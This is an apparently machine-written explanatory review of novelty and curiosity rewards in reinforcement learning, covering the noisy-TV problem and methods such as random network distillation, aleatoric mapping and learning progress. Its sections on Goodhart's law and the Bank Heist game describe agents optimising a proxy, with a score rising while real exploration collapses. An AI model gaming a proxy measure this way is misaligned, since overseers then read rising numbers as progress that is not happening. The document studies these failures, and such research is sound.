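# Distinguishing meaningful novelty from endless trivial variation

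## How a system can produce endless novelty of no value

A novelty measure is a formula that scores how new something is, such as an image, a place in a maze, a way of walking or a question in mathematics. Researchers in artificial intelligence and artificial life (the study of life-like processes in software, hardware and chemistry) use such measures when nobody can specify in advance what a learning system should find. But most new things are worthless. Television static almost never repeats, and a drawer of cutlery can be arranged in millions of ways, so a system that collects novelty can collect either for as long as it runs. Such output is *trivial variation*, meaning it counts as new by some measure but teaches or enables nothing further. Telling it apart from worthwhile novelty without a person watching every step is an open problem for exploring robots, evolutionary algorithms and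 language models that write their own practice questions.

### Why agents came to reward themselves

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions (or probabilities of actions), and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

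This works badly when rewards are sparse. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the examples of a maze with a reward only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it gets any reward. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so if reaching the exit takes twenty correct choices in a row, with four options at each, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until that first success, every policy gets zero reward, so there is no signal to train on.

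The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, for instance whenever something surprises it. The total reward at each step is then

r = rᵉ + β · rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward from the environment, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic part weighs. The agent now has a reason to look around before it has found the exit.

Open-ended learning has no final goal. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes its aim as learning new and interesting behaviours forever, roughly as biological evolution has kept producing new forms of life. A rich environment holds infinitely many possible tasks, and without a final goal, the natural way to choose the next one is by some measure of novelty, but nobody has settled which measure to use. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions of open-ended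 evolution that variously require unending new forms, new kinds of adaptation or an indefinite increase in complexity, and finds no agreed quantitative test. It also cites Taylor's 2002 complaint that most evolutionary simulations could only innovate in a "more-of-the-same" way.

The measures in use fall into three broad families. Counting and distance measures compare an outcome with a record of earlier outcomes and reward it for being rare or far from them. Prediction-error measures reward the gap between what the agent's model predicted and what the agent observed. Growth measures track whether the complexity or diversity of a system's whole output keeps rising.

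### Noise and redundant variation

Trivial variation comes in two kinds, and a filter that stops one may not stop the other. *Noise* is variation that the observer (the person, learner or model judging it) cannot learn to predict from any amount of data. Static is the standard example. *Redundant variation* is learnable, but it only permutes, repeats or rewords what the observer has already mastered. Zhang and colleagues imagine, for example, an agent that spends its days rearranging silverware into slightly different configurations.

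Whether the variation is redundant or noise depends on the observer. If the agent moves the forks itself, it can soon predict where each one will end up, so the variation is redundant. If somebody else shuffles the drawer at random while the agent is not looking, the same arrangements are noise.

Statistics has older terms for part of this. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the world, and *epistemic uncertainty* comes from the learner's ignorance. More data can remove only the second. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds both times, but a dictionary would answer only the question about the word. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting,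 in which a forecaster can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% with little confidence because she has hardly any data.

An exploring agent should seek out epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty, but raw prediction error combines the two. According to Hou and colleagues, this confusion causes the *noisy-TV problem*, in which an agent rewarded for prediction error or novelty tends to stay with a source of unpredictable observations, such as a television showing static. Separating the two uncertainties would deal with noise, but it would help much less with the cutlery, where new arrangements keep appearing even though hardly any uncertainty of either kind remains.

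Even the separation is less clean than the definitions suggest, because "more data" could mean more of the same data or data of a different kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes of object may overlap too much to distinguish on one measured feature, yet become separable once the learner measures a second. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) sharpens the point with an example. A hidden fair coin has already landed. At location 0 the learner sees only fresh flips unrelated to the hidden coin; at location 1 it would see the hidden coin itself. All its data come from location 0, so even a billion observations would tell it nothing about how the hidden coin landed, although a single look at location 1 would settle the question. The learner's uncertainty is therefore ignorance, but more data from location 0 can't reduce it. Likewise, an agent may dismiss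 a question as unlearnable when it has only been collecting data in the wrong place.

### A screen, a drawer of cutlery and five skills

A worked example shows how badly simple measures can rank things. Take three sequences of outcomes.

A screen has 4,096 pixels, arranged 64 by 64, and each one is black or white at random in every frame. The screen can show 2^4096 different images, a number with 1,234 digits.

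A drawer holds ten pieces of cutlery in ten places, and an agent swaps two pieces at a time. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible arrangements. At one swap a second, without repeating any, the agent would take 42 days to go through them all. With twenty pieces in twenty places, it would take about 77 billion years, so in practice the agent would never run out of new arrangements.

An agent in a simple survival game learns five skills, each of which requires the one before it: gathering wood, building a workbench, making a pickaxe, mining stone, and building a furnace.

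Prediction error can be scored in bits of surprise. An outcome that the agent's model gave a probability of one half scores one bit, and one given a probability of one in a thousand scores about ten. On the screen, no model can do better than to give each pixel even odds, so every frame scores 4,096 bits, including the millionth. The drawer has 45 possible pairs to swap. If the model predicts a swap but gives every pair equal odds, the first result of each command scores log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Even if the model has to memorise all 45 commands one by one, the total is at most 247 bits, and the remaining millions of arrangements add nothing. For the skills, the calculation assumes that the model gave each first success a probability of one in a thousand, so each scores about ten bits.

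| Sequence | Distinct outcomes | Surprise at first | Surprise once learned | Total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random screen | 2^4096 | 4,096 bits per frame | 4,096 bits per frame | 4,096,000 bits |
| Cutlery | 3,628,800 | 5.5 bits per unfamiliar swap | 0 | at most 247 bits |
| Five skills | 5 | 10 bits per new skill | 0 until the next skill | 50 bits |

The skills come last when counted by distinct outcomes, with five against more than three and a half million. They are worth having because each depends on the one before it, but this dependence also lowers their count. Five unrelated skills could combine in 32 ways, since an agent might have any subset of them, while five skills in a chain allow only six states, from no skills to all five. Measuring distance would not help either, because two random frames differ on average in 2,048 pixels and so always look far apart.

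Prediction error gives the cutlery a roughly correct score, with a small reward while the agent learns how swapping works and none after that. Whether the cutlery or the skills score higher depends on the learner. One that learns the general rule after two or three swaps gets only 11 to 16 bits from the drawer, fewer than from the skills. But prediction error ranks the screen first by a factor of more than 16,000. No plausible change to the ten-bit assumption would alter that ranking, because a skill would have to produce thousands of bits of prediction error at every step to match the static.

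### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. This is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It happens in schools when pupils study for the exam instead of the subject.

The number of different places an agent has visited is a decent sign of how much it has learned, as long as nobody optimises for it. An agent rewarded for each new place will go wherever the count rises fastest, and it may learn little there. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to the whole tradition of hand-written formulas for interestingness. They argue that an agent can satisfy such formulas with many superficially different but trivial solutions.

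In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how dependable the law is in small simulated environments (grids, trees, and worlds with randomly drawn rules). In each environment, they drew a "true" reward and a second, unrelated reward at random, then blended the two in varying proportions to make ten imperfect stand-ins for the true reward. They optimised the policy for each stand-in with increasing force and measured the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell below a peak it had reached under weaker optimisation.

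Goodhart's law is therefore a common tendency, not a certainty. But 19.3% is not the odds that a novelty measure fails, because most of the stand-ins in these experiments were built to include part of the true reward, while a count of distinct images includes nothing of what makes an image worth seeing. The experiments also used small, finite worlds, which have no equivalent of the screen's practically unlimited supply of high-scoring junk.

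### Novel and learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of open-endedness that includes a filter against trivial variation. A system is open-ended, relative to an observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. The observer has seen everything up to time t and tries to predict what the system will produce at a later time T, with a loss that measures how bad the prediction is. The output is novel if, for any fixed t and any later T, some still later product has a higher expected loss. It is learnable if, for any fixed T, the expected loss shrinks as the observer sees more history. Of the two kinds of trivial variation, the learnability condition excludes noise, such as a television jumping at random between unrelated channels, because knowing the past channels does not help predict the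 next. Hughes and colleagues count steady static as learnable, since an observer can learn that each pixel behaves like a fair coin toss, but they rule it out because it then has no novelty left. Redundant variation also easily meets the learnability condition.

That leaves only the novelty condition to rule out the cutlery rearrangements, and whether it does depends largely on the loss function. An observer who scores predictions by the exact position of every fork may keep finding new layouts hard to predict, while one who considers only what the agent can now do will find nothing new after the first few swaps. Hughes and colleagues openly accept that, under their definition, what counts as interesting depends on the observer's choice of loss function. Leaving that choice to the observer is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what should count as interesting.

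Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They would count only information that improves performance. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. They define the *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. An environment is open-ended if some agent in it can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its reward at least in proportion to time.

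In one of Zhu and Van Roy's examples, each option pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, which the agent learns exactly when it tries the option. Because that amount has infinitely many decimal places, a single try technically reveals an infinite amount of information. Yet identifying the best of ten options takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The rest of the information is new to the agent but useless to it. By contrast, another of their environments has infinitely many switches, each of which the agent can turn on or leave off. Most lose money, but about 16 in 100 make money, so the agent can keep finding profitable switches forever and increase its income with each one.

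This comes closer than learnability does to what separates the five skills from the cutlery. But it requires somebody to supply a reward that defines better performance, and researchers adopted novelty measures because such a reward was missing or too rare to learn from. The theorems also cover only bandits, where an action has no consequences beyond its immediate reward, so they don't apply to gathering wood to build a workbench later.

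## A curious agent and a television showing noise

The noisy television was only a thought experiment until Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put one in a simulated maze and gave an agent the remote control. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, recount that in the same year he described how noise could trap such an agent and suggested rewarding only errors that shrink over time. Researchers revived his original proposal with deep neural networks around 2017, and over the next six years they proposed ways to protect it from noise. Later comparisons found that noise still trapped some of the best-known methods, and Hou and colleagues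 have since returned to rewarding improvement in an agent's predictions.

### Prediction error as a reward

At each step t, the agent sees an image xₜ and takes an action aₜ, and a neural network f predicts what the agent will see next. In most of Burda and colleagues' experiments, f predicted a summary of the next image instead of its pixels. A second network, φ, turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, known as features. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones:

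rⁱₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The squared error measures the same quantity as the bits of surprise in the worked example. If the predictions are bell curves of fixed width, the two differ only by a constant factor and a constant term. As the agent gathers data in one place, f's predictions there improve and the reward falls, so the agent earns more by moving on.

The method did surprisingly well in video games. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments on this reward alone, without showing them the score. With one kind of feature, the agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the 48 Atari games, and an agent playing Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a curious agent has a reason to keep the ball in play, because each missing brick makes the pattern less familiar, while running out of lives brings back the full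 wall that the agent has seen many times.

Burda and colleagues suspect that curious agents do well in games partly because designers lay the games out so that a player who looks for new things also makes progress. In an environment that nobody designed for players, looking for new things may not lead to progress.

### What the features leave out

The choice of φ determines what can surprise the agent. With raw pixels, where φ(x) is x, the agents did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. For the maze, Burda and colleagues compared two alternatives.

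Random features come from a network whose weights are set randomly and never trained. Such a network scrambles the image but usually preserves enough of a simple picture to be useful, and because φ never changes, f has a steady target. But random features don't filter out irrelevant detail, so static on a screen affects them too.

Inverse-dynamics features, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, do have one. A network receives the features of two successive images and has to work out which action the agent took in between. Training adjusts φ to make this guess as accurate as possible. If the agent turned left, the walls have shifted to the right in its view, so φ has to record where the walls are. A screen that flickers regardless of what the agent does gives no clue about the action, so nothing in the training pushes φ to record it. The static then drops out of the features,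 f never has to predict it, and it earns the agent nothing. (The same filter can discard things that matter but lie outside the agent's immediate control.)

Inverse-dynamics features filter out noise that the agent can't affect, but they let in noise that it can switch on with a remote control. Suppose the picture changes only when the agent presses a button. A changed picture then shows that the agent pressed it. To detect the change, the network has to compare the features from before and after, so φ must record enough of each picture to tell one channel from another. But the next channel is random, so f cannot predict the features that training has made φ keep.

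### Nine rooms and a remote control

The maze had nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal, and it could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent never found the goal without an intrinsic reward, but when a curiosity reward was added, it typically ended up reaching the goal every time.

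Burda and colleagues then added a television, and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically with both kinds of feature, but with long enough training, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. This was probably because the goal still carried its own reward, so an agent that stumbled on it a few times had something to learn from besides the television. An agent driven only by curiosity would have no such reward to draw it away from the television.

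The researchers had to build this trap because they had not noticed the effect in any of their games. The maze therefore shows that the trap exists, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent would run into one elsewhere.

### Why the reward never fades

The random screen in the worked example never stopped producing surprise, and the same holds for squared error, as a single pixel shows. Let its brightness X be random in every frame, with every value between 0 (black) and 1 (white) equally likely. If the agent's model predicts the value c, the expected squared error is

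E[(X − c)²] = 1/12 + (c − ½)²

The second term is the model's mistake about the average brightness, and it falls to zero once the model learns to predict 0.5. The first term is the variance of the pixel, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, and no prediction can bring the error below that.

If the model predicts the average of the n frames it has seen so far, its expected error on the next frame is (1/12)(1 + 1/n), which is 0.167 after one frame, 0.0842 after a hundred and 0.0833 after a million. The model learns nearly all it can from the first few frames, but the reward for the millionth frame is still half the reward for the second.

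A new room also gives the agent a reward, but only until the model has learned what the room looks like. Suppose an unfamiliar room gives as much reward as ten frames of static, and reaching it takes 30 steps through familiar corridors. The agent could watch 30 frames of static in that time, so it gets three times as much reward by staying where it is. Rescaling the reward doesn't change this, because it multiplies both amounts by the same factor.

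*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their paper, uses a standard decomposition of prediction error to describe what an agent should look for. The expected squared error is the sum of noise, bias and variance. Bias is the systematic error of a model that cannot represent the truth, and variance is the part that depends on which data the model was trained on. In the pixel example, the noise is 1/12, the bias is zero and the variance is 1/(12n). The agent should look for the variance, which is epistemic, but it observes only the total error.

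The source of the noise need not be random, either. Burda and colleagues note that a weak learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a restricted view of the world can all produce errors that never go away. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a warehouse robot that gets distracted watching another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. The second robot may be following a regular plan, but its movements are as unpredictable to the first as static.

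### Random network distillation and ensemble disagreement

Burda and three co-authors soon proposed another method, random network distillation, which avoids predicting the future at all. It uses a network g with fixed random weights and trains a second network, ĝ, to reproduce g's output on each image the agent sees. The intrinsic reward is the remaining difference:

rⁱₜ = ‖ĝ(xₜ₊₁) − g(xₜ₊₁)‖²

On familiar images ĝ has had practice and the difference is small. On unfamiliar ones it is large.

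This seemed to solve the problem because g is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. Suppose a television has ten channels, each showing one still picture. Even if the next channel is unpredictable, ĝ only has to learn g's output for each of the ten pictures. After that, the agent gets no reward from watching the television.

Static is harder because every frame is new to ĝ, which could only do well by reproducing g over an enormous range of meaningless images. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that if the noise is varied enough, the agent may never learn the function well. The remaining error is epistemic in the strict sense, since ĝ could in principle learn the correct answer for each frame, but it isn't worth knowing what a random network outputs for random images.

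Ensemble disagreement measures the variance term more directly. The agent trains several prediction models and gets a reward when their predictions differ. In a new room the models have little data, so their predictions differ. In front of static they should all eventually predict the same uniform grey, and the reward should disappear. If each model had averaged a different set of 100 frames, the variance between their predictions would be about 0.0008 per pixel, a hundredth of the noise's own variance. However, the method needs several models instead of one. Jarrett and colleagues also note that large networks are hard to train this way and often converge on the same outputs too early, which would end the reward before the agent had learned anything.

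Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested both methods with televisions that the agent could switch on. In MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms and doors on a grid, they added an action that replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. Random network distillation, which had explored well before, explored poorly once this action was available, while ensemble disagreement continued to explore well. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the added action replaced the next frame with a randomly chosen photograph, and agents using either method got stuck on the television. Ensembles did considerably worse with random pixels instead of photographs. The researchers conclude that both methods can escape a television with few distinct images but fail when the supply of new images is large.

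Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, found much the same in a later comparison. Their agent carried the television while searching a 3D maze for a red box, so it could look at fresh white noise at any moment. Over five runs of four million steps each, neither random network distillation nor ensemble disagreement did better than an agent with no curiosity, which earned an average of about 0.85 out of a possible 1. Le and colleagues reached about 0.9 by adding a memory of past prediction errors and rewarding only errors whose pattern was unfamiliar. Unlike the maze Burda and colleagues used, this one could be learned without curiosity, so the experiment mostly measures how much harm the television does and is a weak test of how much curiosity could help.

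### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed their own fix, the Aleatoric Mapping Agent. It estimates how large the noise is and subtracts that amount from the reward, rather than trying to keep noise out of the prediction.

The prediction network has two outputs for each pixel. The first is the predicted value, μ̂. The second is a variance, σ̂², which is the squared error that the network expects to make. Both depend on the current observation and on the action, so the network can predict a large variance for pressing the remote control and a small one for walking down a corridor. For a pixel with actual value x, training minimises

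(x − μ̂)² / σ̂² + λ log σ̂²

The first term penalises an error less if the network predicted a large variance. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large variances, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty for every error by predicting them. For a given average squared error, the sum is smallest when σ̂² equals that average divided by λ. With λ = 1, the variance predicted for static therefore settles at 1/12.

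The intrinsic reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance, added up over all pixels:

rⁱ = (x − μ̂)² − η σ̂²

where η sets how much to subtract. With λ and η both at 1, static earns 1/12 − 1/12 = 0 on average. In an unfamiliar room, the network makes large errors without having predicted a large variance, so the reward is positive.

In a test with handwritten digits, a network received an image of a 0 or a 1 and had to predict the next image. The identical 0 followed each 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 followed each 1. An ordinary prediction network kept producing a much larger reward for the random digits. Subtracting the variance made the rewards equal in the two cases.

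In MiniGrid, an agent with plain prediction-error curiosity visited far fewer places when the television was present, but the television hardly affected the Aleatoric Mapping Agent. In the two video games, the Aleatoric Mapping Agent did much better than all the other methods when the television was present. Without the television, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better than it.

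The average reward from static also depends on λ and η. Substituting the best variance into the reward gives static an average reward of (1 − η/λ) times its squared error. The table compares this prediction with the results that Mavor-Parker and colleagues report for different settings. The Mario figures are the furthest distance reached, and the MiniGrid figures are the number of new states visited.

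| Environment | λ | η | Noise reward left, in theory | Result without television | Result with television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 10 | 2 | 80% | 1,092 | 451 |
| Mario | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 1 | 2 | negative | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 0.1 | 2 | negative | 598 | 641 |
| MiniGrid | 10 | 1 | 90% | 44 | 3 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
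| MiniGrid | 0.1 | 0.5 | negative | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 0.1 | 1 | negative | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 0.1 | 2 | negative | 115 | 107 |

In Mario, the television hurt performance at exactly the two settings where the formula leaves a positive reward for noise. The figures have no error ranges, so a small difference such as 598 against 641 may well be chance. The setting that the television hurt most also gave the best result without a television, which suggests that guarding against noise lowers performance when there is no noise.

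In MiniGrid, the formula fails at λ = 1. Static should earn no reward at that setting, yet the agent found only 5 new states instead of 85. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which made the network less likely to predict large variances. Lowering λ to 0.1 fixed the problem, but they had to find that value by experiment, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment would not have it beforehand.

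Another weakness is that the training formula makes the variance output match the average squared error, whatever causes that error. If something in the environment is regular but hard to learn, the network may raise its predicted variance long before it finds the regularity, and the agent then loses its reward for working on the problem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that the method is not guaranteed to separate the two uncertainties cleanly. They add that the variance estimates may become less reliable as the agent moves further into new territory, where it needs them most.

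### Bank Heist

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a noisy television problem that had not been deliberately added, in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to stop the police. Whenever the car leaves one maze for another, the banks reappear in random places. In videos from Pathak and colleagues' 2017 work, an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity endlessly drove in and out of the mazes while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

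Adding the variance subtraction to inverse-dynamics curiosity freed the agent from this loop. A version working on raw pixels learned that the police leave the car alone if it robs no banks, so it had very long games in which to explore. Of its five runs, two explored the maze well, two explored it extremely well, and in one the agent eventually stopped exploring.

In the 2021 experiments, the trapped agent's score rose as its exploration collapsed, because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car and the agent collected the money without going anywhere. The score would have made the trap look like progress, so Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured how much of the maze the car had covered.

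### Working out the noise afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues start with the example of a bet on a die. A player bets on six and loses. She couldn't have predicted the loss, but afterward she can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which fully explains the loss. She has nothing more to learn about the game. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't have made that inference, and might learn something from another bet.

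Their method, Curiosity in Hindsight, therefore rewards the agent for outcomes that it can't explain even afterwards. It assumes that the next observation is a fixed function of the current observation, the action and a hidden variable z that contains all the randomness:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, zₜ₊₁)

In the bet, z is the roll of the die. The agent never sees z, so after every step the method goes through the following stages:

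1. A generator network looks at the observation, the action and the outcome, and produces an estimate of z.
2. A reconstruction network receives the observation, the action and the estimated z, and tries to rebuild the outcome. Its squared error is the first part of the reward.
3. A critic network measures how much z reveals about the observation and the action. It has to pick out the z that belongs to a given observation and action from a batch of others. The better it can do this, the larger the second part of the reward.

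The generator and the reconstruction network learn to make both parts small, while the agent looks for situations in which they are large.

The critic stops the generator from simply copying the outcome into z, which would make reconstruction perfect from the start and leave the agent no reason to explore. It penalizes any information in z that depends on the observation or the action. What lies behind a door depends on which door the agent opens, so the reconstruction network has to learn it. A frame of static depends on nothing that came before, so z can contain the whole frame without a penalty. Reconstruction then succeeds, and the agent gets no reward for watching the static.

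The argument needs one more step when the agent has a remote control, because the static then appears only after a particular action. Jarrett and colleagues use a mathematical result that any such randomness can be rewritten as if it were independent of the action. A random value is drawn at every time step, and the action only determines whether it has an effect. They prove that if the networks can represent the environment exactly and training finds the best solution, the reward falls to zero everywhere the agent goes, even in front of the static.

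BYOL-Hindsight adds the method to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity algorithm that predicts its own learned features of future images. The first test was a small maze with four moving blocks to get past and a marker behind each. The agent saw only the 5 by 5 grid of squares around it. Without noise, BYOL-Explore, BYOL-Hindsight and random network distillation all reached the four markers. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two, while the other two methods explored the whole maze. When a layer of random pixels covered the view a quarter of the time, random network distillation also did worse. In the last setting, the pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore immediately got stuck on that action and random network distillation did badly, but BYOL-Hindsight performed as well as it had without noise. Each result comes from three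 runs.

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game of linked dungeon rooms that is notoriously hard to explore. Jarrett and colleagues made it unpredictable with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. With intrinsic reward alone, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. BYOL-Hindsight found about 25% fewer rooms than it did without sticky actions, and its score was about 75% lower. Jarrett and colleagues attribute these drops to sticky actions also making the game harder to play. The agent dies more often, so it spends most of its time in the early rooms even though it eventually finds later ones. On the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, BYOL-Hindsight did better than BYOL-Explore in the large majority, though with only one run per game.

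BYOL-Hindsight also did far better than BYOL-Explore in Bank Heist, where Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration by the score. They argue that the score is a fair guide because a curious agent has to rob banks and stop police cars to survive and see new cities. That may be true of their agent, but in the earlier experiments the score rose while the car was going nowhere, so the number of rooms found in Montezuma's Revenge is stronger evidence.

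In practice the method did not fully separate noise from novelty. The reconstruction error in Montezuma's Revenge became very small but did not reach zero, so z missed some of the randomness and the agent still received a little reward for it. Some predictable information also leaked into z, although the critic suppressed much of it. This leakage lets the agent explain an outcome in hindsight before it has learned to predict it, which reduces its reward for a real discovery. How well the method controls leakage depends on the critic, which is itself a network in training. If the critic fails to detect a connection between z and the agent's situation, nothing else in the method will penalise it.

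## Rewarding learning progress instead of surprise

The methods described so far mostly keep surprise as the reward and try to remove the noise from it. In November 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead. Prediction errors on static never shrink, so an agent rewarded for improvement should stop seeking it out. The agent should also stop seeking out the cutlery drawer once it can predict every swap. This improvement, called *learning progress*, could therefore filter out both noise and redundant variation with a single measure. However, it is hard to measure because the agent sees only individual errors, which vary by chance.

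### The proposal of November 1991

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes two ways in which an exploring agent wastes time. It can go over parts of the world that it already predicts well, or it can stay in parts where its predictions are unlikely to get any better. His agent has a model M, which predicts the next observation, and a "confidence module" C, which learns how large M's error usually is in each situation. After every step the agent trains both, and its intrinsic reward is the fall in C's estimate:

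rⁱₜ = C_before(xₜ, aₜ) − C_after(xₜ, aₜ)

If the expected error falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the agent gets a reward of 0.05, and if it rises, the reward is negative. The agent maximises the sum of future rewards, so it will pass through familiar places to reach one where it expects to learn.

Schmidhuber tested rewarding learning progress in a simulated world of 100 states, which responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. With this reward, its model's error on the fixed rules fell up to 10 times faster than when the agent acted at random. That figure is the best case, and random action was the only comparison, but the agent did find the states where it could learn and concentrated on them.

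Later accounts often simplify the formula. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, test a version without C:

rⁱₜ = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁)

Here e is the prediction error on the latest transition (a step from one observation to the next), θₜ is the model before it trains on that transition, and θₜ₊₁ is the model afterwards.

Without C, the agent can keep getting rewards from random noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a pixel of random brightness between 0 and 1, then moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the actual value. Its error on that frame always shrinks by a tenth, even though the next frame will be unrelated. The error averages 0.25, so the agent gets a reward of about 0.025 per frame for as long as it watches and the model keeps adjusting at that rate. The original formula avoids this because C's estimate rises after a large error and falls after a small one, and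 once C has settled, these changes cancel out on average.

Progress can also be negative. If somebody rearranges the maze, the agent's predictions get worse, and the formula penalises it for going where it once again has something to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may be sub-optimal and propose ignoring the sign. Ignoring the sign is only safe if the agent averages its progress first. Chance fluctuations in measured progress average out to zero only if they keep their signs, so an agent that dropped the sign at every step would find static rewarding again. Schmidhuber's paper already contains a variant that averages first. A network predicts the average change in M's output, and the reward is the absolute value of that prediction.

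### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues applied the idea to image-based environments with Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). Its dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The error ε is the logarithm of f's mean squared error over all pixels. LPM trains f only at intervals, so there is always a current version and a previous one.

A second network, the error model g, estimates the error that the previous version of f would have made in the same situation. It learns from a short queue of recent errors. The reward is the difference between this estimate and the current error:

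rⁱₜ = g(xₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

The agent measures εₜ before f has trained on the new observation, so memorising a frame of static doesn't count as progress.

Suppose an agent can either open a door, which always reveals a white pixel (brightness 1), or switch on a television, which shows a pixel of random brightness. Its model starts by predicting 0.5 for both, and each update moves a prediction halfway towards the average of what the agent has seen. The television's average is about 0.5, so that prediction stays near 0.5.

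| Version of f | Door: prediction | Door: squared error | Door: LPM reward | Television: average squared error | Television: average LPM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | 0.083 | – |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 1.39 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.0156 | 1.39 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.0039 | 1.39 | 0.083 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would prefer the television after the first update, but with LPM the reward for the door stays higher. The television's rewards of zero are averages, and individual frames can differ widely from them. A frame with brightness 0.9 gives a reward of −1.55, and one with brightness 0.55 gives 2.61. With more pixels, the reward varies less because the mean squared error hardly changes from frame to frame. For a screen of 64 by 64 such pixels, the standard deviation of the reward is only about 0.014.

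The door's reward stays at 1.39 because the logarithm makes the reward depend on the factor by which the error falls. After ten updates the prediction is off by less than a thousandth, and the next update would still earn 1.39. LPM could in principle keep rewarding an agent for improving predictions that are already good enough, but in practice a network's error eventually levels off, which ends the reward.

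### From handwritten digits to Atari

Hou and colleagues first repeated the test with handwritten digits, where what follows a 0 is predictable and what follows a 1 is random. LPM's rewards for both kinds of transition settled at zero after about 150 training steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent's rewards took about 400 steps to do so, and until then an agent using them would have favoured the random digits. A third method, EDT, rewards states far in time from those the agent remembers from the current episode. It gave the random digits a higher reward throughout.

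In the second test, agents explored a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, seeing it as colour images. Hou and colleagues compared three conditions: no noise, a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. The agents received only intrinsic rewards, and the results were averaged over ten runs.

Hou and colleagues write that LPM covered the most ground in every condition, with an average of 1,347.6 places, 95.3 more than the next best method. But according to the caption to their graph, EDT covered the most in the noise-free maze, with 1,276.1 places. The caption lists 1,434.0 places for LPM with the noisy wall and 1,340.0 with the photographs, so its average implies about 1,269 in the noise-free maze. EDT's lead of seven places there is negligible. LPM's coverage of about 165 more places with the noisy wall than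 without it is odder, and Hou and colleagues do not explain it. Noise should not help an agent that ignores it, so some of the differences in this experiment probably have nothing to do with how well a method handles noise. That makes a lead of 95 places less convincing.

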